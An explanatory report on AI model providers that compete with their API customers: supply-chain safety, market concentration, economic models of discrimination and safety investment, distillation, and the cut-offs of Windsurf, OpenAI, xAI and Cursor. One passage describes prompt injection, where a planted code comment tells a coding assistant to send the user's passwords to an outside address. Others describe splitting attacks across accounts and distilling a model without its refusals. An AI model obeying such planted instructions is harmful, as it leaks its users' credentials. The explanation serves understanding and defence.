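# AI model providers that compete with their own API customers, and what this does to safety

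## Who builds on whose model, and who can keep it safe

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models that can serve as the base for many applications. A company that trains a foundation model and sells access to it is a provider, and a company that builds its product on a provider's model is an application developer. These providers also sell their own applications, such as ChatGPT, Claude Code and the Gemini app, which are called first-party products. When a first-party product does the same job as a customer's product, the provider competes with a company it supplies.

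Owners of app stores, search engines and online marketplaces have long competed with businesses that depend on them, and competition authorities have mainly considered the effects on price, choice and innovation. With AI models, this competition may also affect safety, because an application developer cannot make its product safe alone. It depends on the provider for safeguards (measures around a model that prevent or detect harmful use or behaviour), notice of changes to the model, and information about flaws and attacks. A provider with a competing product may have a reason to give its rivals less of this support, or to give it later.

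### How a request reaches the model

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, describes the AI industry as a stack of four layers: chips, cloud computing, foundation models and applications. Each layer depends on the ones beneath it. The conflict between providers and their customers arises between the foundation model and application layers.

A startup with no model of its own might sell a coding assistant that uses another company's model. When a programmer asks the assistant to fix a bug in a login page, the startup's software collects the files that seem relevant and adds its standing instructions and a list of tools the model may use. It then sends all of this to the model's provider through an API, the interface that lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive its answers.

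When a request reaches the provider, a separate program called a classifier may check it for signs of harmful use. Routing software then sends the request to a particular version of the model, but if the classifier has flagged it, the provider can instead refuse it or send it to a fallback, which is a different and usually weaker model. The model often writes a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before its answer, and the provider can show, summarise or hide this trace. The provider then stores the request and answer, unless the customer has a zero data retention agreement.

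In a coding assistant, the model's answer is usually a tool call, such as an instruction to open a file or run a test. The startup's software decides whether to carry it out, then sends the result back to the provider in the next request. One bug fix can take dozens of these rounds.

Cursor ran largely on Anthropic's models in early 2026, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), while Anthropic sold its own product, Claude Code, to the same programmers. The investor research site Sacra describes Claude Code as reading a project's files, editing them, running commands and tests, and producing changes for a person to review. Developers can also reach Claude through other companies, including cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock. The AI company xAI reached it through Cursor until Anthropic blocked that use.

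All of this concerns closed-weight models, whose providers don't release the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Anyone can download open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's or Alibaba's Qwen family, and run them on their own hardware. A startup that does so keeps its own logs and decides when to change versions, but it also has to supply the classifiers and misuse monitoring that a closed-model provider would run.

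### What each side can make safe

Some safety work requires the model's weights or access to all customers' traffic, and only the provider has those. If the model too readily writes code for stealing passwords, a startup using it can add an instruction or a filter, but the tendency stays in the model until the provider retrains it. The provider also receives requests from thousands of applications. An attacker can split a break-in into small, harmless-looking jobs and spread them over several accounts and products, leaving a pattern that no single developer can see. Only the provider can keep an old snapshot, a dated and fixed version of the model, running while customers test the new one.

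Other safety work depends on facts about the user and the setting, which the developer is better placed to know. The startup can check whether the programmer works for the company whose code is open on the screen. It also decides whether the assistant can reach the live database or only a test copy, and which commands need a person's approval. The provider mostly sees text, and a request to find weaknesses in a hospital's server reads much the same whether it comes from the hospital's security contractor or an intruder. A claim of permission in the request doesn't prove that the sender has it, but the startup may have the signed contract.

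Many failures involve both sides. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a comment in a code library that tells the assistant to send the user's passwords to an outside address. The provider can train the model to ignore such instructions, and may notice the same comment in many customers' requests. The startup knows which parts of a request came from the programmer and which from a downloaded file, and it can stop the assistant from sending anything out. The startup needs to know how often the model still follows hidden instructions so that it can decide how much freedom to give the assistant. The provider needs reports of successful attacks because it can see the tool call in its logs but not necessarily the damage.

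Suppose instead that the assistant deletes a table of customer records. The cause may be the permissions the startup gave it, a new model version that asks for confirmation less often, or a fallback to a weaker model that nobody told the startup about. The startup has the record of commands and the provider has the record of versions and routing, so finding the cause may require both.

A provider that sells its own coding assistant has both records in-house. Anthropic's Claude Code team can in principle ask colleagues what changed in the model last week, whereas Cursor has to rely on what Anthropic publishes or chooses to tell it. Part of any gap between a first-party product and its rivals will therefore come from ordinary integration, even if nobody decides to withhold anything. The fact that competitors have poorer information is, on its own, weak evidence of a plan to hurt them.

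### A market with few suppliers

The number of providers a developer can choose from partly determines how much this dependence matters. The most cited figures come from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, whose 2025 market report (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) put enterprise spending on generative AI at $37 billion. Of that, $19 billion went to applications, $12.5 billion to foundation model access through APIs, and the rest to training and data infrastructure. Several writers on competition policy, including Ramzanali and Rajan, have since quoted the $37 billion as spending on model access alone, which makes that market look about three times its actual size.

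The next edition, Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), measured "deployment" spending, which rose from $33 billion in 2025 to $177 billion by September 2026. The companies that train the leading models took 69% of this spending, up from 50%.

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, as its reports disclose, and its method leaves room for judgement. For the 2025 shares, it asked 495 decision-makers at US enterprises how they divided their AI work among models, weighted the answers by each company's usage, and checked the results against published financial figures where these existed. Not all other counts put Anthropic first. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that slightly more businesses on the corporate spending platform Ramp pay Anthropic than pay OpenAI. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported a survey in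 which 162 enterprises named their main platform for building agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. OpenAI came first and Anthropic third. A survey by another venture capital firm, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, estimated shares of spending and also put OpenAI first.

| Count | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
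|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues, 2025 | Enterprise API spending | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Menlo Ventures, 2026 | Enterprise API spending | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | Businesses on Ramp that pay the company | 44.8% | 40.6% | not given |
| Marshall, August 2026 | Primary agent platform | 11% | 33% | 24% |
| a16z, after May 2025 | Enterprise AI spending | not given | about 56% | not given |

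These measures are not interchangeable, because a company can pay Anthropic for a coding tool and still build its own agents on OpenAI's platform. The ranking is therefore uncertain, but the concentration is much less so. On Menlo's figures, the three companies held 88% of API spending in 2025 and 95% in 2026. Open-weight models are an alternative that the spending figures understate, since they account for 19% of usage but only 4% of spending. New suppliers can also grow quickly. Kharazian found that 6.3% of businesses on Ramp paid SpaceXAI in October 2026, up 2.2 percentage points in a month.

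### Why providers sell applications too

The usual explanation for why providers compete with their customers is that selling access alone may not pay for the models. Brookings sets out the argument that the leading models have become similar in ability, competitors copy each advance quickly, and prices fall towards cost, while data centres require enormous investment. It cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that investors would need $650 billion a year in revenue from AI products to earn a 10% return. Applications could bring better margins because customers find them harder to compare and replace.

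Prices are falling. On Ramp, the average price of a million tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure usage) dropped 21% in a single month in autumn 2026. But buyers don't seem to treat models as a commodity, since they would then have little reason to favour one seller. Menlo reports that Anthropic's share of API spending rose by 15 points in a year, and in Kharazian's data the most capable models still took 69.5% of spending in October. Providers may be entering applications as much because their models are strong as because model prices are falling.

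Model providers first competed with their API customers in coding, where Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, OpenAI sells Codex, and Google has Gemini Code Assist and Antigravity. In February 2026, Anthropic released law and finance plugins for its workplace assistant, Claude Cowork, and shares in the information companies RELX and Thomson Reuters fell. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, describe how OpenAI has expanded partly by buying a series of application developers in coding, personal finance and health technology. They also reported in May 2026 that SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, would probably buy Cursor, in which case a model provider would own the leading independent coding assistant.

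Menlo Ventures estimates that enterprise spending on the providers' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, raising their share of all enterprise spending on coding tools from less than a quarter to about 70%. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) attributes all $24 billion to Claude Code and Codex. The independents have lost most of their share of the market, but spending on their tools has so far kept growing, by a factor of 2.9 to $10 billion.

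### Distillation

A provider that sells access to its model also runs the risk that a customer will copy it through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The copier sends the teacher a large set of prompts, saves the answers, and adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to give the same answers. Someone with full access to the teacher can also use the probabilities it assigned to the words it did not choose, which makes each example more informative. An outside customer normally gets only the text, but enough good text will still pass on much of the teacher's skill. Reasoning traces and records of a coding agent's work, including its failed tests and corrections, are especially useful because they show the steps as well as the result.

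A coding startup collects such records through its normal business, so a provider may struggle to tell a legitimate customer from one copying its model. Some customers also train their own models. Tully and colleagues noted that Cursor had built an internal model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

A foundation model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, but a student model trained on its outputs may acquire part of its ability for the price of the API calls and a much smaller training run. According to Brookings, OpenAI's and Google's terms in March 2026 forbade customers to develop competing models this way. Anthropic's terms went further and forbade building a competing "product or service", which could in principle cover a coding application whose maker trains no model.

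Providers also have a safety reason to object to copying. Classifiers, account checks and misuse monitoring run on the provider's machines, so a copier who trains on the teacher's answers does not get them. The teacher's tendency to refuse dangerous requests carries over only if the refusals stay in the training data, and the copier can delete them. The student could end up with some of the teacher's skill at, say, finding security holes, but few of the limits on its use. If the copier then publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. The danger depends on what the student has learned, so a copy trained on routine bug fixes is less worrying than one trained on working attacks.

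Many measures against distillation serve both purposes, but some also create safety problems. Hiding reasoning traces denies copiers their best training material, but it also removes text in which an honest startup might have noticed its assistant going wrong.

### Treatment, motive and effect

A claim that the provider's double role makes AI less safe has three parts, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

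The most direct test of whether a provider treats its competitors differently is to compare its own product with a customer's rival product that sends the same kind of request. Providers can also favour one customer over another. OpenAI's startup fund has invested in Harvey, a legal application, and Ramzanali and Rajan point out that this gives OpenAI an interest in Harvey's success over that of other legal startups. A developer notices at once when a provider refuses its requests, but slower service or a slightly less effective safeguard is harder to detect.

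If there is a difference, the motive may be to weaken a rival, but the provider may also be short of computing power, bound by law, or worried about misuse. Ramzanali and Rajan themselves accept that a provider should refuse to serve terrorists and may slow down spammers. A provider can also have several motives at once. When Anthropic cut off the coding startup Windsurf in 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy it, Anthropic spoke of not wanting to supply OpenAI, but it was also selling Claude Code to the programmers Windsurf served.

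Measuring the effect on safety requires comparing outcomes, such as how often attacks on the assistant succeed, how often it runs destructive commands that nobody approved, and how long a known flaw stays open. An outside product can be compared with the provider's own product or with itself before the change. Commercial harm is not a substitute for these measures, because a startup that loses its model may go out of business while its users move to an assistant that is just as safe. Safety can also suffer when a provider treats every customer alike and has no bad motive, for example if it fails to give any of them a warning they needed.

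## When a supplier gains from treating a rival customer worse

Long before AI providers began supplying their own competitors, economists studied other companies that did, mainly in telecommunications and computing. They showed when such a company profits from giving a rival worse service, but they didn't deal with safety. More recent papers model how AI providers and application developers divide the work of making a product safe, though in these models no provider competes with a customer.

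### Raising rivals' costs

Competition law has long dealt with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals close and then raises its prices. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, argued that a firm can often do better by making its rivals' business more expensive. Predatory pricing costs the large firm more than its victims, because it sells more units at the low price, and the reward comes later, if at all. A rival whose costs have gone up cuts its output quickly, so the large firm can profit straight away by raising its price or taking more of the market, even if the rival stays in business. Some ways of raising rivals' costs, such as a mandatory product standard that keeps rivals out, cost the large firm almost nothing.

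The strategy is profitable if it raises the price the large firm can get for its current output by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. If customers would stop buying at the slightest price increase, the firm gains nothing by weakening a rival. Salop and Scheffman also describe a version in which a supplier charges its downstream rivals more for an input, loses some profit on the input, and makes a larger profit on the finished product.

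*The incentive for non-price discrimination by an input monopolist* (Economides, 1998) studies suppliers that lower quality instead of raising the price. At the time, local telephone companies in the United States wanted to enter the long-distance market, and long-distance companies still needed the local companies' lines. In the model, one firm is the only seller of an input and also owns one of the companies that turn the input into a finished product. It charges all these companies the same price, w, but can impose an extra cost, r, on the ones it doesn't own, for example through slow order handling, poor connections or software features that it discloses only to its own subsidiary. The supplier collects no revenue from r.

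Raising r reduces total output, so the supplier sells less of the input. It also raises the price of the finished product, so the supplier's subsidiary earns more on the units it was already selling, and the subsidiary sells more units. Economides proved that, under standard assumptions about demand, these two gains always exceed the loss, so the supplier does best by raising r until its rivals leave the market.

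For example, suppose the supplier has one rival, the price of the finished product is 100 minus total output, and each unit of the input costs the supplier 10 and sells for 30. Under equal treatment, the supplier earns 1,678 in total and buyers pay 46.7 for the finished product. If the supplier raises the rival's costs by 10 per unit, its own profit rises to 1,800. If it raises them by 25, the rival sells nothing, the supplier earns 2,025, and buyers pay 55.

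The result also holds if poor treatment makes the rival's product worse instead of more expensive to produce, which is closer to the AI case. With straight-line demand, it holds even when the supplier's subsidiary is less efficient than its rivals, although the supplier may then have to raise their costs a lot before it gains. Regulators sometimes set a minimum price for the subsidiary's product, equal to the input price plus the other costs of production, so that rivals can match it. That doesn't protect rivals here, because they also bear the extra cost r and so lose money at the minimum price.

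A supplier gains nothing, however, by making the input worse for everyone, including its own subsidiary. So if a safety problem affects an AI provider's own application as badly as its rivals' applications, the wish to weaken those rivals doesn't explain it.

The conclusion that the supplier should completely drive out its rivals depends on the strong assumptions that the supplier is a monopolist, its customers cannot buy elsewhere, and the input price is fixed. If the supplier could charge rivals more, it would prefer to do that, because in these equations a dollar added to w hurts a rival as much as a dollar added to r, but the supplier keeps the dollar added to w. Lowering quality becomes attractive when something holds the price down, as regulators did for telephone companies. A price list that applies to all API customers could have a similar effect for an AI provider, because the provider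 could not raise the price for a rival without also raising it for the many customers that don't compete with it.

### Why a supplier may want its customers to do well

The main reply comes from the Chicago School, a tradition in economics and law that is sceptical of antitrust intervention. Farrell and Weiser (2002) set it out in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* and call it ICE, because the platform owner "internalises complementary efficiencies". Good applications make a platform more valuable, and the owner can collect part of that value by charging more for the platform. Even a monopolist should therefore give outsiders access whenever they can do something better or more cheaply than it can.

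A startup that builds an excellent legal assistant on a provider's model brings the provider API revenue from law firms that the provider did not have to win itself. CERRE's *Mandating Openness in Regulated Markets* (2026) describes the same benefit for platforms in general, where outside companies specialise, innovate faster, and add products that make the whole system worth more. The provider also benefits when the assistant is safe, because if it leaks a client's documents and the firms stop using it, the provider loses that revenue.

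Farrell and Weiser find ICE persuasive in many cases, but they give eight reasons why a monopolist might close its platform when openness would be more efficient. They see no comparable list of reasons why it would open the platform too far. ICE is therefore a good reason to ask why a provider would harm a customer, but we can't conclude from ICE alone that it wouldn't.

ICE and Economides reach opposite conclusions largely because they assume different things about the outside product. In Economides's model, the rival sells the same thing as the supplier's subsidiary, so it mostly adds competition. ICE applies best when the outsider brings in customers the supplier would not otherwise reach. A company with years of hospital contacts that sells hospitals a records assistant probably creates new usage for the provider. A general coding assistant draws many of its users from the same group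 as the provider's own coding product, so each user it gains may be one the provider loses.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, warn that the makers of foundation models could extend their market power into the applications built on those models. But they note that a concentrated market might lead these companies to take more account of accidents and misuse, because competition can push them to release products quickly and spend less on safety research.

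### A worked example

Suppose a rival application has 1,000 users and worse treatment by the provider drives away 100 of them. The provider made $8 a month on each user's API requests, so it loses $800 a month. It earns $15 a month on each of the 100 who joins its own application instead.

| Of the 100 who leave, number who join the provider's application | API margin lost | Margin gained | Net result per month |
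|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $800 | $600 | −$200 |
| 54 | $800 | $810 | +$10 |
| 70 | $800 | $1,050 | +$250 |

The provider breaks even when just over half of the departing users join it, because $8 is a little over half of $15. If the others move to an application that uses the same provider's API, the provider still earns $8 from each of them, so fewer of the 100 have to join. If its margin on API sales rises, more of them have to join.

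The table leaves out the price increase that accounts for much of the gain in Economides's model. If the provider's application already has 10,000 users and weaker competition lets it charge each of them two cents more a month, the $200 loss in the first row disappears. Withholding help can also save money. If answering the startup's security questions takes $300 of staff time a month, the provider would gain $100 by ignoring them, even if only 40 users switch.

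But the startup might notice the worse treatment and move its remaining 900 users to another provider, which would cost the first provider $7,200 a month. A 3.5% chance of that cancels the $250 gain. Customers with a real alternative supplier therefore have some protection, but three companies receive almost all enterprise API spending, so the alternative may also sell a competing application.

The provider may also take some of the blame for accidents. Suppose an accident at the startup would cost the provider $1 million in lawsuits and lost business. If worse treatment adds even a 1 in 4,000 chance of such an accident each month, the expected cost is $250 a month, which cancels the gain. A provider that expects the public to blame only the startup would estimate a much lower cost.

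A provider trying to win a rival's users would gain more from giving the rival slower service than from weakening its safeguards, because few people can tell that an assistant has become easier to fool with a prompt injection until something goes wrong. Safety support seems more likely to suffer because it costs the provider money and mostly benefits a competitor than because the provider wants to drive the rival's users away.

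Safety could improve or worsen. In the last row of the table, 70 people have moved to an application that may be better protected than the one they left, while the 900 who stayed may be worse off.

### Who pays for safety in an AI supply chain

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing application developers. In the paper's example, the developers are travel agencies that use chatbots, and the provider does not sell travel itself. When a customer asks about the terms for cancelling a booking, an agency's chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, which damages the agency's reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can make this less likely by paying for more safety training.

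The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, n.
2. The provider and each developer bargain over the fee for using the model.
3. Each developer decides how much safety work, k, to add for its own product.
4. The developers compete by choosing how much to sell.

Before adopting AI, every developer has the same cost per unit sold. With AI, its cost per unit becomes:

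c = a + b/(n_eff)^β

Here a is what the product would cost if the AI model were perfectly trained. The rest is the cost of accidents that better training could prevent, and b sets the size of that cost. n_eff is the effective amount of safety training data behind the product, and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. If β is 0.5, a developer needs four times as much data to halve this accident cost.

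The effective amount of data is n_eff = k + n^ρ, where k is the number of the customer's own examples and n is the number of the provider's. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general data carries over to a particular use. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples help a travel agency as much as 100 of its own.

Tsoy solves the game backwards from the last step. A developer with lower costs sells more and earns more, so each developer adds safety data until one more example would cost more than the accidents it prevents. Each developer therefore has a target for the total effective level of safety data, and supplies whatever the provider has not, or nothing if the provider has already reached the target. When the provider adds more, developers add less, but the total never falls.

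In the basic version, the provider pays nothing for accidents, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because a safer model is worth more to developers and so brings higher fees. The provider and each developer split the gain from their deal over the developer going without AI, and the provider's share depends on its bargaining power.

### Why the provider may do too little

The provider may underinvest in safety because it pays the full cost before bargaining starts but receives only a share of the benefit. Suppose some extra training costs the provider $70 and would be worth $10 to each of ten developers. The industry would gain $30. If bargaining gives the provider half of each developer's benefit, it receives $50 and loses $20, so it doesn't do the work. The developers would be better off paying for it together, but each negotiates its own fee.

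Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider does about a quarter of the safety work that would maximise industry profit when developers also invest, ρ is 0.5, and the provider charges a subscription and has half of the bargaining power. Charging per token instead widens the gap because it discourages use, which leaves less profit to share. Under some conditions in this model, the provider can also invest more than the industry optimum.

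The developers have the opposite problem. They spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a developer that makes its chatbot safer counts the customers it wins from the others as a gain, but not the others' loss. With two developers, moderately similar products (a similarity of 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β at 1, their target is 15% above the industry optimum. With ten developers and a similarity of 0.9, it is almost three times the optimum.

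Such products aren't necessarily too safe, because industry profit leaves out the harm to users that companies never pay for. Adding competitors doesn't always raise safety either. With more developers, each sells less and has less reason to invest, so total investment can fall even while it remains above the industry optimum.

In an extension, Tsoy makes the provider liable for accidents in its customers' products. If the law only moves part of the existing liability from developers to the provider, safety investment stays the same, because the provider recovers its costs through higher fees. Adding new liability makes accidents more expensive, which encourages safety work, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which discourages it. Investment rises if safety work can prevent most of these accidents, but otherwise it can fall.

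Tsoy analyzes ordinary errors that more training data can reduce and excludes catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that access to AI never lets one developer drive the others out of the market. This assumption rules out the outcome that Economides predicts when a supplier competes with its customers.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a more worrying result about rules that apply only to application developers. In the simplest version of their model, a provider and one developer first agree how to divide the revenue. The provider then brings the product to some level of safety, and the developer raises that level further. Revenue grows with the final level, while each company's cost grows with the square of the improvement it makes.

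In one example, with all costs and revenue set to 1, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without any rule. If the two companies split revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 and earns a profit of 0.1875. Now suppose a regulator requires the developer's product to reach 0.49, slightly below its current level. The provider can then stop investing, because the developer has to reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market. The developer complies, and its profit falls to about 0.005. The provider's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

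A rule set at or above the safety level the companies would have reached anyway cannot lower safety in this way. A rule for both companies can also raise both safety and profits. If the provider must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it earned without rules. A simple promise would not achieve this, because once the provider has done its part, the developer earns more by stopping short of 1.

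Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to the earlier model's quadratic costs and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. In the equations of that earlier model, by Laufer and colleagues, a developer without a rule adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives. If the provider cuts its own work, the final product becomes less safe and earns less, which hurts the provider too. A rule protects the provider from that loss by forcing the developer to make up the difference. In Tsoy's model, developers already make up the difference without a rule, because they aim for a target level of safety. A rule below that target changes nothing. A stricter rule makes developers do more, and the provider does at least as much as before.

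The timing of the bargain also matters. Laufer and colleagues fix the revenue split before anyone invests, so the developer bears the full cost of complying. In Tsoy's model, the fee is set after the provider invests, and a provider that leaves more work to its customers has to accept a lower fee. A standard API price seems closer to the fixed split, because it doesn't change when one customer's safety costs go up.

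In both models, safety is a single quantity that either company can increase. In practice, only the provider can do some of the work, such as retraining the AI model. If the provider neglects that work, a developer may be unable to compensate, however much it spends.

### How open a provider chooses to be

Providers also decide how much to share with their customers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models this choice as a level of openness, which includes anything that makes an AI model easier to adapt, from documentation, tools and stable interfaces to downloadable weights. The analysis does not include safety, but much of what a developer needs to make a product safe would count as openness.

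An established provider sets its fee and its openness, and one developer builds an application on its model. Later a second provider offers an alternative. Openness leads the developer to use the first model more, but some of what the provider publishes also makes it easier to switch to the second. Experience with the first model makes switching harder, because it doesn't carry over. The developer stays if that experience is worth at least as much as the help it gets from the published material in switching.

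Xu and colleagues identify three strategies. When experience matters little, the provider is fully open, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave (Harvest). When experience matters more, it can pay the provider to keep the high fee and publish less (Defend). When experience matters a great deal, the provider may do best with a low fee that encourages use and enough openness to support it (Dominate). Openness can therefore fall and then rise as experience becomes more valuable. A law that requires full openness can backfire in the Dominate case. The provider can no longer keep the customer, so it has no reason to hold its fee down, and the harm from the higher fee may outweigh the benefit of openness.

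A provider can thus have a commercial reason to withhold information from customers even if it sells no application, since it may want to keep them from leaving. Checking whether customers in markets the provider has not entered receive the same poor documentation helps distinguish this motive from an attempt to hurt a rival.

### If the provider also sells applications

| Model | Does the supplier compete with a customer? | Do the companies choose how safe to be? |
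|---|---|---|
| Economides | Yes | No, only the quality that rivals receive |
| Laufer and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | No | No |
| Tsoy | No | Yes |

Xu and colleagues come closest to combining the two in a version where the provider merges with the developer. The merged company stops charging itself a fee and becomes fully open, which raises profits and benefits users if experience with the model matters enough. But the market had only one developer, so the merger leaves no rival customer to treat badly.

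None of the four models covers what happens to safety when a provider competes with its customers. The effect on safety has to be inferred from their equations, and its direction depends on the kind of safety work.

Selling applications should make a provider invest more in work that improves the model for everyone. The training that costs $70 brings $100 in benefits. A provider with no application receives half of that, or $50, so it does not do the training. If its own application accounts for half of the benefit, it keeps that $50 and bargains for half of the other $50, so it receives $75, which is more than the training costs. The incentive could be strong in coding, where most enterprise spending already goes to providers' own agents. Rivals also benefit and may compete harder, but Economides found that a supplier loses when it raises everyone's costs, which suggests that it would still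 gain by lowering them for everyone.

A provider that competes with its customers can gain by keeping some safety help for its own team, such as early warning of a flaw or a better tool for detecting attacks. Suppose a tool costs nothing to share and is worth $10 a month to a rival developer, and the provider could charge $5 for it. If the safer rival would then take $6 a month in profit from the provider's own application, the provider would lose $1 a month by sharing the tool. A provider without an application would gain $5 a month, so it would share.

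So the same company might put more into the safety of its model and less into helping rivals use that model safely. Average safety could go up while the gap between its own application and its rivals' applications widens. Which effect is larger depends on how much safety work goes into the model itself and how many people use the rivals' applications.

Rivals' own investment in safety could fall too. In Tsoy's model, a developer's safety target depends on its sales, because a larger business saves more by preventing each kind of accident. With β at 1, a developer that loses half its sales lowers its target by about 29%. A provider that takes customers from a startup could therefore make the startup's product less safe even if it withholds no safety support.

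Liability might also matter more than it does in Tsoy's extension, where moving liability to the provider has no effect on safety because the companies settle the fee and the developer's safety work together. But a real provider makes many decisions about support after a customer has signed up, and a contract can't list them all in advance. If the provider had to pay for part of the damage when a rival's product failed, it would have less to gain from the users who switched to it as a result.

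## Cutting off customers that compete

The most drastic step a provider can take against a rival is to stop supplying it. Cut-offs also leave a better public record than subtler mistreatment, because the customer often complains. Between June 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic stopped supplying Claude to three companies that either were rival AI labs or seemed about to join one. OpenAI announced a cut-off in August 2026 but later reversed it.

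### What the contracts forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (November 2026 wording) allow customers to build products on Claude and sell them to their own users, but not to "access the Services to build a competing product or service". The clause covers applications as well as models, since training a competing model is only one of its examples. On a literal reading, a startup that builds a coding assistant on Claude breaks the rule, because Anthropic sells Claude Code. Anthropic's consumer terms contain a similar ban.

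Anthropic doesn't enforce the clause this way, since it has supplied Cursor and many other makers of coding tools. The terms mention an exception for uses that Anthropic has expressly approved, but it is unclear whether this covers competing products or only resale. Large customers can negotiate their own contracts, while small developers have to guess what Anthropic will tolerate. A product can also start to compete without changing. For example, legal research tools gained a rival in early 2026, when Anthropic released its law plugin.

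OpenAI's rule is narrower. Its Services Agreement of May 2025 bars customers from using the model's answers to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", with certain exceptions. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists a newer version that took effect on 1 January 2026. The restriction appears to have survived, because Brookings described it the same way in March 2026. A legal assistant that runs on an OpenAI model doesn't break this rule merely by competing with ChatGPT. A startup that trains its own small coding model on OpenAI's answers might break it, even if it never sells the model separately.

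Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March, also prohibit customers from using its developer services to "develop models that compete with the Services". These additional terms do not ban competing applications. Of the three providers, only Anthropic has a standard clause that covers applications as well as models.

Providers also differ in how much warning they give customers. Anthropic can end a standard contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. If it reasonably believes that a customer has broken the competition clause, it can suspend access sooner, and it promises only "reasonable efforts" to give written notice. The customer cannot claim lost profits or the cost of finding another supplier. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, either side could end the contract early only if the other became insolvent or failed to fix a serious breach within 30 days.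 But OpenAI could suspend a customer without warning when reasonably necessary because of a breach, a legal requirement or a security emergency.

### Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI

In June 2025, Varun Mohan, then chief executive of the coding startup Windsurf, said that Anthropic had cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf looked for other suppliers of Claude, withdrew the models from its free users and promoted Google's Gemini instead.

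OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Cognition bought Windsurf in July. Windsurf's customers regained full access to Claude, even though Cognition's coding agent, Devin, competes with Claude Code. Anthropic therefore seems to have objected more to OpenAI owning Windsurf than to Windsurf being a competitor.

Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself a few weeks later, and *WIRED*'s report of 1 August 2025 doesn't mention any advance notice. According to *WIRED*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with its own models on coding, writing and the handling of dangerous requests. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of Anthropic's terms. OpenAI replied that AI companies routinely test one another's models to measure progress and improve safety.

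Anthropic said that OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking and safety testing. This exception matters because a rival lab has the skill and the motive to find faults in Claude. Later that month, the two companies published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models earlier in the summer. But Anthropic made the exception in a statement to the press, and the competition clause in its standard terms has no exception for safety research, so a rival that wants to test Claude while developing its own model needs Anthropic's permission.

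In January 2026, engineers at xAI found that Claude had stopped responding in Cursor. Tony Wu, a co-founder of xAI, wrote to staff, in a message that reached the press, that Cursor had called this a new Anthropic policy towards all major competitors. He expected the block to hurt xAI's productivity but also to push the company to build its own coding tools. Anthropic kept supplying Cursor's other customers, so someone had to identify xAI's engineers among Cursor's users. Again, there was no public sign of advance notice.

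### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

In June 2026, SpaceX, which had merged with xAI that February, agreed to buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in stock. According to Fortune (2026), the purchase was meant to give SpaceX a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. SpaceX and Cursor were already training a model together.

The sale closed on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave SpaceX 76 days' notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership, and that it was giving the longest notice the contract provided. Cursor would keep access to existing models until the cut-off date but would not get new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

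OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. It also cited its greater responsibility for how customers would use Astra.

IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interprets the withdrawal commercially, saying it made access to models "a competitive instrument" and strengthened OpenAI's Codex. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* treats the decision as an escalation of the feud between Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Cursor's Michael Truell said his company had regarded OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following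 SpaceX Acquisition*.

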